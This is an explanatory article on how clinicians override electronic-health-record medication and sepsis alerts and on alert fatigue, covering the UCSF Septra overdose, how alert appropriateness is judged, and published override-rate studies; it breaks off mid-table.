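# Clinician overrides of clinical decision support, and alert fatigue

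## What a clinical alert is and what counts as overriding it

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient during care. It runs inside the electronic health record and can provide a ready-made set of orders for pneumonia, a reminder that a vaccination is due, or a warning that a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes. The warnings are called clinical alerts. Hospitals and clinics use them mainly to prevent adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by medicines. (An error that could have injured the patient but did not is called a potential adverse drug event.) Other alerts are meant to identify patients who are becoming dangerously ill.

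In the United States, alerts spread quickly along with electronic records. Robert Wachter, a physician and patient-safety specialist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), estimated that 10% of American hospitals and doctors' offices worked digitally in 2008 and that probably more than 70% did by 2015. The federal government spent about $30 billion between those years to get them to switch, Wachter says in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015).

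Clinicians dismiss most of the warnings they see, even those labelled critical, according to *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Whether they are right to do so depends on what the software checked and what the clinician knew.

### From order to bedside

Suppose a doctor on a hospital ward wants to prescribe an antibiotic. She opens the order entry system, the part of the electronic health record in which clinicians order drugs and tests (much of the literature calls it CPOE, for computerized provider order entry). She picks the drug from a list and fills in the dose, the unit, the route and how often the patient should take it. The software checks the order against a library of rules, using the patient's age, weight, allergies, current medicines and recent laboratory results from the record. If the order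 meets a rule's conditions, an alert appears.

She can then cancel the order, change it, say by halving the dose, or override the alert, which means going ahead with the order despite the warning. Many systems ask her to choose a reason for the override from a standard list or type one in, and they log it with the alert and the override. Most research on overrides relies on these logs. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, reports drawn from them do not always capture everything that went into the decision, or the outcome of an error to which an override contributed.

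The order next goes to a pharmacist, who reviews it on another screen with its own alerts and either approves it or contacts the doctor. A dispensing robot or pharmacy staff then pick out the medicine and send it to the ward. At the bedside, a nurse scans the barcode on the package, and usually one on the patient's wristband, and the software checks both against the order. The scan catches the wrong drug, strength or patient, but it does not test whether the order itself was sensible.

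### The main types of alert

Most medication alerts come from a few checks on the order. Sepsis and deterioration alerts are based on the patient's measurements, so they can fire when nobody has ordered anything.

| Type of alert | What the software looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | Two drugs that may harm in combination | The blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect |
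| Allergy | A drug that matches a recorded allergy, or is related to one | Amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy on file |
| Dose | An amount outside the usual limits | Ten times the normal dose of morphine |
| Duplicate | The same drug twice, or two of the same kind | Ibuprofen on top of naproxen |
| Kidney function | A drug that failing kidneys clear poorly | Metformin when laboratory results show severe kidney disease |
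| Age | A drug that is risky for the very young or the old | A sedating antihistamine for a patient of 85 |
| Sepsis | Signs of a life-threatening reaction to infection | Fever, fast pulse and an abnormal white-cell count together |
| Deterioration | Vital signs that are getting worse | Falling blood pressure and rising breathing rate over some hours |

Alerts also differ in whether the clinician must respond to them. An interruptive alert, typically a box in the middle of the screen, must be answered before work can continue. A passive alert, which might be a coloured icon or a line of text beside the order, can be left unread. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* collects findings that clinicians miss high-risk alerts that don't interrupt them and are annoyed by low-risk alerts that do. It recommends interrupting clinicians only for severe warnings.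 Health services still struggle to follow this advice. *Evaluation of a clinical decision support design guideline* (Awad, Loveday and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public health system of New South Wales, Australia, wrote a design guideline because its staff had come to rely too much on interruptive alerts. One user interviewed for the study singled out a step in the guideline that uses the size of the risk to choose between a passive and an interruptive alert.

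Interruptive alerts are either soft stops or hard stops. A soft stop lets the clinician proceed with a click or by giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the order, either outright or until someone else approves it. Nearly everything written about overrides concerns soft stops, because only they leave the decision with the clinician who sees the alert.

The word "override" fits an interruptive medication alert well, because the clinician enters an order, sees a warning against it, and goes ahead with a decision that is recorded. It fits other alerts less well. A doctor who never opens a passive alert has not decided anything, and one who closes a sepsis alert may already have started treatment or be on the way to the patient's room. Researchers therefore have to choose what to count, and their choice affects the rates they report. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption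 Rates*, which examined prompts about preventive care and chronic disease, counted a response only when the alert led to an action, such as placing an order or documenting a diagnosis. Acknowledging, deferring and dismissing all counted as no response. A clinician who read a prompt, agreed with it and acted on it later by another route would therefore be counted the same way as one who never read it.

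### The 2013 overdose at UCSF

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy at UCSF's Benioff Children's Hospital swallowed roughly 39 times his intended dose of a common antibiotic, after the order had passed every step from the doctor's screen to the bedside scan. Bob Wachter, then chief of hospital medicine at UCSF, sat in on the hospital's inquiry a few weeks later. In The Hospitalist's *Bob Wachter's New Book Examines Healthcare in Digital Age*, he describes getting consent from the hospital's leaders, the clinicians involved, the patient and the patient's mother to write about the case. The case became the core of *The Digital Doctor* (2015), his book on the computerization of medicine.

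The boy had NEMO deficiency syndrome, a rare genetic condition that causes repeated infections, and had come in for a routine colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. Salber (2015) gives the doses in *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age*, a review of the book. A pharmacist had told the resident, a doctor still in training, to correct her original order so that the dose would be 160 mg, or one tablet. She typed 160, meaning the total, but the unit on the order was milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The system therefore produced an order for one tablet per kilogram, or 38½ tablets. (This implies that the boy weighed about 38.5 kg. Most accounts, including UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), round the number of tablets up to 39.) The pharmacist's safety check had worked, and the resident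 made the error while acting on the correction.

The doctor then got an alert that this was an overdose, and she clicked past it. Her colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet. The pharmacist also got an alert and clicked past it. Wachter reports in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that the hospital's doctors received 30,000 such alerts in a month and its pharmacists 160,000. This pharmacist was working with three others in a space the size of a camper van, and alerts were coming up on every other medication.

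A robot then picked the tablets. Wachter suspects that in earlier days a technician pouring them from a jar would have stopped halfway and asked what was going on. The nurse who received them was covering an unfamiliar ward, and the dose seemed large to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016). She scanned the first tablet, and the scan confirmed that the order was for 39. She thought the boy might be in a research programme. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, and he took all 39.

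Later he complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt numb all over. These symptoms were the first sign to anyone that something had gone wrong, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

Wachter counts five or six chances to catch the error, but only the alerts to the doctor and the pharmacist were automated checks of the dose itself. Both were soft stops, and both people clicked past them. After that, the robot could only fill the order, and the scanner could only confirm that it had been filled correctly. The nurse knew that the order must have gone through a doctor and a pharmacist, and she took the scan as further evidence that the dose was right.

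The doctor and the pharmacist dismissed a correct warning. The nurse made the opposite mistake by letting a scan settle a doubt that was correct. This is close to automation bias, which psychologists define as accepting a machine's advice when one's own information shows it to be wrong. GBH quotes Wachter's explanation that "we've gotten so used to it being righter than we are".

Nearly every public account of the overdose goes back to Wachter, and a single case cannot show how often such errors happen. PSNet describes a similar case, in which a busy resident who did not know the ordering system prescribed far too much phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, and overrode the dose alert. The hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode an alert of its own, and a community pharmacy did not question the dose of 500 mg three times a day. The patient suffered temporary toxicity. The hospital then made the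 slip less likely by changing the order's default frequency from three times a day to once, but left the alert unchanged.

### Why an override is not in itself an error

Despite these cases, overriding an alert is usually the right decision, because a rule uses only a few facts about the patient and the clinician often knows more. The patient may have taken two interacting drugs together for years, with regular blood tests. The recorded allergy may be an upset stomach from childhood. A dose far above the usual limit may be right for a dying patient who has grown tolerant to morphine. According to PSNet, the vast majority of alerts from order entry systems have no clinical consequence, so clinicians should ignore them in most cases. An override is called appropriate when reviewers, using stated criteria, judge it clinically justified.

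Judging an override thus takes two verdicts, one on the alert and one on the response. McCoy, Waitman and colleagues (2012), in *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts*, built a method around this idea and gave names to the four outcomes. Laid out as a grid, they look like this:

| | Right response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid alert** | Success: the clinician heeds a warning that fits the patient | Provider non-adherence: the clinician overrides a warning that called for action |
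| **Invalid alert** | Justifiable override: the clinician goes ahead, correctly | Unintended adverse consequence: the clinician follows a mistaken warning, to the patient's cost |

Both clicks in the Septra case belong at the top right. The bottom right is easy to forget because a log records it as an alert that worked. For example, if a doctor withholds the best antibiotic because of an allergy the patient does not have, the system counts the warning as accepted.

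Clinicians can have good reason to override many alerts for a single patient. HealthExec's *Study examines negative consequences of EHR alert fatigue* describes a two-year-old in intensive care at Stanford's children's hospital, with an allergy to sulfonamide antibiotics on file. In one month, staff overrode more than 100 drug-allergy alerts that had no basis in evidence. The report attributes complications in the child's care to the volume of these alerts, so alerts that clinicians are right to dismiss may still cause harm.

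McCoy and colleagues tried their method on a system that warned about medicines for patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. According to HealthExec's *JAMIA* report, expert reviewers judged 391 of 487 alerts appropriate to display, a positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct about the patient) of 80%. Clinicians at first overrode 400 of the 487 alerts (82%), but the reviewers found the clinicians' response inappropriate in only 82 cases (17%).

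Those figures do not fit neatly into the four cells, because in at least 222 cases the alert was valid and overriding it was also acceptable. Even if all 82 wrong responses were overrides, 318 overrides were acceptable, and only 96 alerts were invalid. The reviewers judged whether the alert should have appeared separately from how necessary and urgent a response was, so a valid alert did not always require an immediate change. Clinicians changed or stopped 228 of the drugs within 24 hours. Since they had overridden all but 87 of the alerts, at least 141 of those changes came after an override, and a log that ends at the override would record them as ignored warnings.

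The reviewers' judgments are also less certain than the percentages suggest. Before they settled their differences, the reviewers agreed on 85% of the alerts and 78% of the responses, which the researchers rated as moderate and fair reliability. The study covered one system with one fairly precise kind of alert, so the 17% should not be applied to other systems. The method of judging both the alert and the response can be used elsewhere, though. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a passive medication alert system, which did not require physicians to respond.

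Alert fatigue is a decline in appropriate responses to alerts, caused by too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. A clinician who overrides a hundred invalid alerts in a week has made no mistake, but fatigue has set in if the clinician then overrides a valid one out of habit.

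## How alerts are generated and why many do not fit the patient

Most irrelevant alerts come from software that is working as designed, but whose rules are too crude to separate patients in danger from the many who are not.

### From a drug code to a warning

Most hospitals license drug rules from a company such as First Databank rather than write them all themselves. The rules come in a knowledge base, which is a database of interactions, dose limits and allergies.

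When a doctor picks a drug, the order entry system stores a code for it. In RxNorm, a standard American drug vocabulary, the transplant drug cyclosporine has one code as a capsule, another as an oral solution and a third as eye drops. All three share an ingredient (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022, *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*). To check for interactions, the software typically pairs the drug's ingredient, or its whole class, with each drug the patient already takes and looks up each pair in a knowledge base. Adding an eleventh drug therefore takes ten look-ups. If a pair is listed, the software retrieves its severity grade, and the hospital's settings determine whether a warning of that grade interrupts the doctor, appears without interrupting or stays hidden.

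Some rules add conditions about the patient. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had one for amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid. It fired if the patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year.

Severity grades are less objective than they look. Micromedex, a widely used database, sorts interactions into contraindicated, major, moderate and minor. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* counted 41,713 pairs that Micromedex grades as major, or 64% of its list, so a hospital that shows only the top two grades still shows most of the list. Other databases grade the same pairs differently. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* looked up 107 interactions in three databases, of which Micromedex rated 65 as major, Drugs.com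 24 and Lexicomp 17. Databases also differ in which interactions they list. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* found 1,684 interactions, of which only 318 were in all three databases it compared.

### Why suppliers and hospitals prefer to warn

Database developers know that users complain of too many alerts, but they also worry about omitting a needed warning, according to *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* (Chou, Boyce and colleagues, 2021). The law gives them reason to worry more about omissions. If a patient dies of an interaction missing from the database, the family's lawyer can point to the omission, whereas if a doctor dismisses a needed warning because the last fifty were useless, there is a record that the warning appeared. A hospital that switches off the alert for an interaction takes on some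 of the same risk, so it also has a motive to leave the alert on.

Drug labels add to the pressure. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) examined 73 overridden alerts that a commercial system at Brigham and Women's classed as contraindicated. The hospital's own experts had put only 12 of these in the top tier of its previous system. Wong and colleagues still thought hard stops reasonable for such combinations because the manufacturers' package inserts list them as contraindicated.

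Regulation has a similar effect. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) asked an expert panel at the Mayo Clinic about eight alerts that accounted for 40% of overrides of interruptive alerts in its hospitals. The panel attributed four of the eight to regulatory requirements, such as documenting blood transfusions or planning a patient's discharge.

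### Facts the rules leave out

Chou and colleagues write that most interaction rules look up drug ingredients without considering dose, route or timing. They cite work by Seidling and colleagues on statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, in which more than half of the interaction alerts were inappropriate because the software did not consider the statin's dose.

How a drug is given matters because very little of it reaches the blood from an eye drop or a cream. A transplant patient who swallows cyclosporine needs regular checks of the drug's level, but someone who uses cyclosporine eye drops for dry eyes does not. A rule based only on the ingredient recommends the checks for both. The same mistake can silence an alert that should fire. Several hospitals had a rule that suggested a beta-blocker for heart patients who were not taking one. Timolol eye drops, a glaucoma treatment, contain a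 beta-blocker, so the rule counted patients who used them as already treated. In another case in Wright and colleagues' 2022 series, a nasal spray for dry eyes suppressed an alert to offer smokers help, because its ingredient is also a stop-smoking drug. One of the researchers discovered the fault after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

Clinicians interviewed for *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* found the warnings more useful when a patient took the interacting drugs regularly and over a long period, but many rules give the same warning for a single dose.

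An alert can reappear at every renewal even when the patient has already tolerated the same drugs. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* describes a system for kidney transplant patients in which doctors could override an alert without further action, but the alert reappeared with each later prescription, including refills.

Allergy alerts depend on a list that staff may have filled in years ago and never corrected. The commercial system at Brigham and Women's let staff mark a reaction such as nausea as an intolerance rather than an allergy. Only 23 of the 697 allergy alerts that clinicians overrode involved an entry marked that way. The drug most often involved was codeine, which commonly causes nausea and itching without an allergy.

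Chou and colleagues estimated how many alerts the missing facts would remove. They chose eight drug combinations whose alerts clinicians at an Arizona hospital had overridden more than 1,000 times each in three months, and wrote rules that used details such as dose, age and potassium level. They then tested the rules on three months of the hospital's records. Simple look-ups would have produced 3,020 alerts, and the new rules classed 1,584 of them (52%) as needing no special precautions. That included all 849 alerts for the antidepressant citalopram with drugs that affect heart rhythm, but only 4 of 468 for warfarin with antidepressants. Because the team chose combinations with many overrides, 52% is probably higher than the share for interaction alerts in general. The rules also rest on expert judgment, and nobody checked them against what happened to the patients.

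### Why a sensitive rule can be mostly wrong

Better rules would still produce many false alerts, because serious harm from any one interaction is rare. Three numbers determine an alert's positive predictive value:

- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous orders on which the rule fires.
- Specificity is the share of harmless orders on which it does not fire.
- The base rate is the share of all orders that are dangerous.

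Suppose clinicians enter N orders. Then N × base rate of them are dangerous, and multiplying this by the sensitivity gives the number of correct alerts. The other N × (1 − base rate) orders are harmless, and multiplying this by (1 − specificity) gives the number of false alerts. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives the positive predictive value (PPV), and N cancels out:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

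This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. In a hypothetical example, an interaction would cause serious bleeding in 20 of every 10,000 orders for a drug. A rule with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity would catch 19 of those 20 orders, but it would also fire on 998 of the 9,980 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct. The table shows the effect of changing one number and keeping the others fixed.

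| Change | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 998 | 1.9% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 20 | 998 | 2.0% |
| Specificity rises to 99% | 19 | about 100 | 16% |
| Base rate rises to 2% | 190 | 980 | 16% |

Making the rule more sensitive, which is what fear of an omitted warning encourages, hardly changes the result. Raising the specificity, or applying the rule only to patients at higher risk, improves it about eightfold. (The same arithmetic limits models that predict sepsis.)

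A plain look-up performs even worse among patients who are prescribed both drugs. It fires for all of them, so within that group its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is zero. With those values, the formula gives a PPV equal to the base rate, so the alert does not help distinguish which of these patients are in danger.

The result also depends on what counts as a correct alert. *Drug-Drug Interactions and Actual Harm to Hospitalized Patients* (2024) distinguishes between potential interactions, clinically relevant interactions (those that could harm the particular patient), and actual harm. The review *Drug–Drug Interactions in Nosocomial Infections* cites a meta-analysis that found potential interactions in 64.9% of hospital patients and clinically significant ones in 17.2%. Reviewers who ask only whether an alert was relevant will therefore report a much higher PPV than those who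 count injuries.

### Reviewed alerts in Seoul

Some systems do badly even by the easier standard of relevance. Park and colleagues studied the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, where 374,133 medication orders produced 39,286 alerts between August 2019 and June 2020. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the records behind 382 of the alerts and judged 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. Physicians responded correctly to 13 of those 28 and wrongly overrode the other 15.

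The 7.3% applies only to the sampled alerts, not to the whole system. The researchers chose alerts for 20 medications whose alerts physicians often overrode, expecting these to be less relevant than the rest, and excluded interaction alerts. Most of the sampled alerts concerned doses. The reviewers agreed only moderately on relevance (a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

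The kidney-injury alerts that McCoy and colleagues studied had a PPV of 80%. These alerts covered only patients who already had that injury, so the base rate was far higher. The two figures come from different hospitals and reviewers, but they differ in the direction Bayes' rule predicts.

### A home-built system and its commercial replacement

In May 2015 Brigham and Women's switched to a commercial record system from one it had built and used since 1993. Wong and colleagues compared alerts overridden in three intensive care units in the last three months of 2011 with those overridden in the same months of 2015.

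| | Home-built system, 2011 | Commercial system, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Medication orders | 42,097 | 36,800 |
| Overridden alerts of the four types studied | 1,030 | 5,535 |
| Overridden interaction alerts | 326 | 4,566 |
| Override rate for interaction alerts | 72.9% | 97.0% |
| Overridden kidney-function alerts | 11 | 268 |

Interaction alerts account for nearly all of the increase. Over the years the hospital had adjusted the old system's rules with the help of published evidence, an expert committee and user feedback, and it lost most of that work in the switch. The new system also repeated interaction warnings, and staff overrode each distinct warning about a given patient more than three times on average (4,566 overridden alerts from 1,390 distinct warnings).

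The kidney alerts had become more numerous and less useful. The old system calculated the patient's kidney function and adjusted the default dose, whereas the new one warned that a change was needed without suggesting a dose. Two-thirds of the overridden kidney alerts were for potassium or magnesium orders, most of which were for a single dose or followed the hospital's own protocol.

Clinicians also overrode comparable warnings more often in the new system. For alerts about combining the sedative haloperidol with other drugs that affect heart rhythm, they overrode 73% of 82 in the old system and 96% of 453 in the new one. Wong and colleagues take this as support for alert fatigue, but the new system also showed all its alerts together when doctors signed their orders, rather than one by one during ordering, and let them override several at once. The extra alerts may also have been less relevant.

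The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the systems, because it includes every grade of interaction from the new system but only the middle of three tiers from the old one. The old system also produced inappropriate alerts. Most of its overridden alerts about elderly patients concerned a laxative, and a warning meant for newborns had been firing in adult intensive care. A pharmacist reviewed 43 cases in which patients received both drugs of a contraindicated pair and found no injuries. With so few cases, the true rate of injury could still be as high as about 7%.

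### When rules break

A rule can also malfunction, or stop working as its designers intended. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four such failures in the outpatient record system that Brigham and Women's Hospital built itself.

In one case, the internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099 in November 2009, but nobody updated the drug's alert rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued, and new patients would not have triggered one in their first year anyway. The number of alerts therefore declined too gradually for anyone to notice. Adam Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013 while demonstrating the system. By then, the fault had suppressed an estimated 9,774 alerts.

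A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead failed for 850 days because someone, apparently by accident, had added conditions about the patient's sex and smoking status without specifying any values, so the conditions could never be true.

The other two failures produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, the system issued about 1.24 million reminders when the researchers would have expected 381,000. A healthy two-month-old boy's chart showed reminders for mammograms and Pap smears. In the fourth case, a drug classification service restarted with a fault and reported that no drug belonged to the class that includes aspirin, so for 19 days the software recommended such drugs for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already taking them.

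Of 29 hospital informatics chiefs who answered the team's survey, 27 had experienced malfunctions. The sample was small and not representative, but a larger collection of cases shows that the problem is not limited to Boston. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues analysed 68 cases from 14 American sites. The most common cause was a mistake in building a correctly designed rule. A more mundane failure occurred at a hospital that relied on a staff member to switch on its flu vaccination reminder each year. The reminder stayed off in two separate years because that person was on leave.

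In 33 of the 68 cases the rule fired when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. The rest displayed the wrong text or slowed the record system down. Failures to fire are probably more common than these counts suggest, because users reported 37 of the malfunctions and are much more likely to notice an absurd alert than a missing one. Another five were found through comments that clinicians typed when overriding alerts.

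An alert can become a nuisance even if nobody changes its logic. In April 2023, a Mayo Clinic alert about patients who lacked the right isolation precautions suddenly began firing far more often. Al Wahsh and colleagues found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. The clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19 at about that time.

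## How often medication alerts are overridden and how often that is justified

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of medication alerts. Reviewers who checked the patients' records judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Some of this variation reflects real differences between hospitals, but much of it comes from how researchers count overrides and what standard they use to judge them.

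### What goes into an override rate

The override rate is the share of displayed alerts that clinicians override. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports the rate for two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Between June 2015 and December 2017, the software displayed 4,446,730 alerts, all soft stops, and physicians overrode 4,231,743 (95.2%).

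Almost 80% of those alerts were duplicate-drug warnings, so the total mostly reflects one type of alert. Prescriptions that combined tablets of different strengths into one dose caused some of these warnings. For example, a single prescription for 9 mg of warfarin made up this way could set off several duplicate alerts.

The override percentage also doesn't show how many alerts doctors override. In Riyadh, physicians on inpatient wards overrode roughly eight times as many alerts per drug order as those in outpatient clinics, even though they overrode a slightly smaller share (93.6% versus 97.8%). This is because the wards produced more than 320 alerts per 100 drug orders, compared with about 39 in the clinics.

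The override rate also depends on which alerts are counted. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) covers a specialist hospital whose software has three levels of alert. The software intercepted 96.9% of flagged prescriptions at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level. Across all three levels, 67% of flagged prescriptions went ahead. Excluding reminders lowers the figure to 44%.

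Repeated alerts also inflate the override count, because a single uncorrected allergy entry can add dozens of overrides. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined a year of allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 alerts, but these alerts concerned only 9,111 patients, an average of 11 each. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy.

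Alert logs can understate the override rate. If a doctor cancels an order after an alert and then enters the same order again, the log may show the alert as accepted. In the Seoul emergency department, Park and colleagues counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. They reviewed 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as accepted, and concluded that 355 of the 382 (92.9%) were overrides, so at least 155 of the logged acceptances were overrides. Their earlier study, based on logs alone, had reported a rate of 61.9%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the hospital had changed its supplier of alert rules and the later sample consisted of drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

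Logs can also make the override rate look too high. A clinician may click past a warning and later do what it advised, as happened with at least 141 of the drug changes in the kidney-injury study by McCoy and colleagues. Some alerts also let the clinician postpone the decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined prompts about treating high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 prompts and asked for a reminder at the next visit in another 14.6%, so counting postponements as overrides would raise the rate to 74%. More than a third of those who overrode said they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, so their overrides were not clear rejections of the advice.

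A few prescribers who trigger many alerts can raise the overall override rate. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, counted 4,120 kidney-related medication alerts over three years at practices affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals. Of the 584 prescribers who triggered them, 40 accounted for almost half. Those 40 overrode 90.5% of their alerts, while the other 544 averaged 70%, and the overall rate was 78.2%.

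The override rate is different when averaged over prescribers instead of alerts. *Provider variation in responses to warnings* (2016) analysed 157,482 responses from 1,717 prescribers and reported an average override rate of 45.2% per prescriber. A 2014 outpatient study by Nanji and others, apparently of the same alerts, reported that 52.6% of alerts were overridden. The rates probably differ because heavy users have more influence on the average when every alert counts equally.

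### How reviewers judge an override

Researchers cannot tell from an alert log whether an override was justified, so they take a sample of overrides and have pharmacists or physicians read the patients' charts. The reviewers usually apply written criteria for each type of alert.

For the kidney alerts, Cho and colleagues' reviewers checked the patient's kidney function over the previous six months, whether the record supported the prescriber's stated reason, and whether the patient had tried a substitute drug. They judged 85 of 289 overrides appropriate (29.4%). In most of those 85, the patient's kidney function had fallen temporarily or was close to the threshold. The reviewers judged 35.8% of overrides on renewed prescriptions appropriate, but only 2 of 43 (4.7%) on new ones.

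Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, found that primary care prescribers overrode 60.2% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts. They used a two-stage method to assess whether overrides were appropriate, sampling eight from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. A panel first screened the drug pairs. It counted an override as inappropriate if the combination could, for example, cause a sharp fall in blood pressure or a toxic excess of serotonin, and as appropriate if one of the drugs was an eye drop or a cream. By these criteria, 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) were appropriate.

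A pharmacist then read the records of those 338 patients to see whether the prescriber had followed through, for instance by ordering a clotting test within three weeks. The prescriber had done so for 214 of them. The published figure is 68.2%, but it would have been 43% if the definition had required follow-through.

Reviewers usually agree with each other. Poly and colleagues report kappas of 0.79 to 0.97. Good agreement shows that reviewers apply the criteria consistently, but the criteria may still be too strict or too lenient. Cho's team kept revising theirs until the reviewers agreed on more than 90% of 50 test cases. Park's three reviewers also wrote criteria, but their kappa for whether the physician had responded correctly was only 0.28. (Kappa tends to be low when nearly all cases belong in one category, as they did here.)

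The Riyadh study gives an idea of how much the results depend on the criteria for an appropriate override. In a pilot, while still developing their criteria, the researchers judged that 59% of 92 randomly chosen alerts had been overridden appropriately. In the main sample of 307, they judged 79.5% appropriate. The main sample contained similar numbers of most alert types, although duplicates made up most of the real total. Weighting each type by how often physicians overrode it raises the figure to about 87%, so the mix of alerts does not explain the gap. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it either.

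Hindsight is harder to remove, because a reviewer reads the whole record, including what happened later, while the prescriber may have given the alert only a few seconds. A bleed that followed an override can make the decision look worse than it did at the time. Hindsight can also make an override look better justified than it was. In 80 of the overrides that Slight and colleagues examined, the prescriber had selected "other" and given no explanation, yet the reviewers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them. Those overrides may have been defensible, but nobody knows whether the prescribers had those reasons in mind.

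### Rates by type of alert

The overall rates combine very different types of alert, so the table gives the lowest and highest figures for each type in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. Only 15 of the 23 studies judged whether overrides were appropriate.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
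| Formulary (suggests a drug on the preferred list) | 61–85% | 57–83% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Patient's age | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

These figures come from the review's study-by-study listing, which differs slightly from the ranges in its abstract. The abstract gives 63.4% as the lowest share of allergy overrides judged appropriate, but in the listing that number is an override rate. The abstract also starts the range for kidney-related overrides at 27%, leaving out a study that found 12%. The 0% for drug interactions comes from a study that reviewed only 15 such overrides.

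The rate at which clinicians override alerts is easily confused with the share of overrides that are justified. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a hospital in Medina overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. They compare this with earlier work and say that clinicians override 98% of duplicate alerts, but in the inpatient study that number comes from, 98% is the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate.

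That study, Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate alerts. Reviewers judged about 60% of all the overrides appropriate, but the share varied enormously by type:

- 98% for duplicate drugs
- 96.5% for allergies
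- 82.5% for formulary substitutions
- 26.4% for age
- 2.2% for kidney function

The 2014 outpatient study had a similar pattern. Poly and colleagues list its rates as 92% for allergies, 82% for duplicates, 39% for age and 12% for kidney function.

Reviews have long tended to find allergy overrides justified. *Are Overrides Appropriate?*, a presentation slide, reports that clinicians at Brigham and Women's overrode 80% of 7,761 inpatient allergy alerts between August and October 2002. Reviewers read the charts for 300 of the overrides and found every one justified. Only 6% of the alerts involved an exact match between the drug ordered and a drug on the patient's allergy list. In Birmingham two decades later, the share was 9.7%. The other alerts concerned related drugs, and the relationship was often too weak to matter.

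Riyadh is an exception, because allergy overrides were the least often appropriate there. Of the ordinary allergy overrides, 62% were appropriate, compared with 43% in a separate category called "new drug allergy". Each figure is based on only 37 cases, but together they are a reason for a hospital to check its own allergy alerts before switching any off.

### Why the verdicts vary so widely

Much of the variation comes from differences in alert quality. The table below compares how a careful clinician and one who overrides everything would respond to the same 100 alerts. The comparison is simplified by treating every valid alert as one that calls for a change.

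| Valid alerts | Clinician | Overrides | Share of overrides justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | Judges every alert correctly | 90 | 100% |
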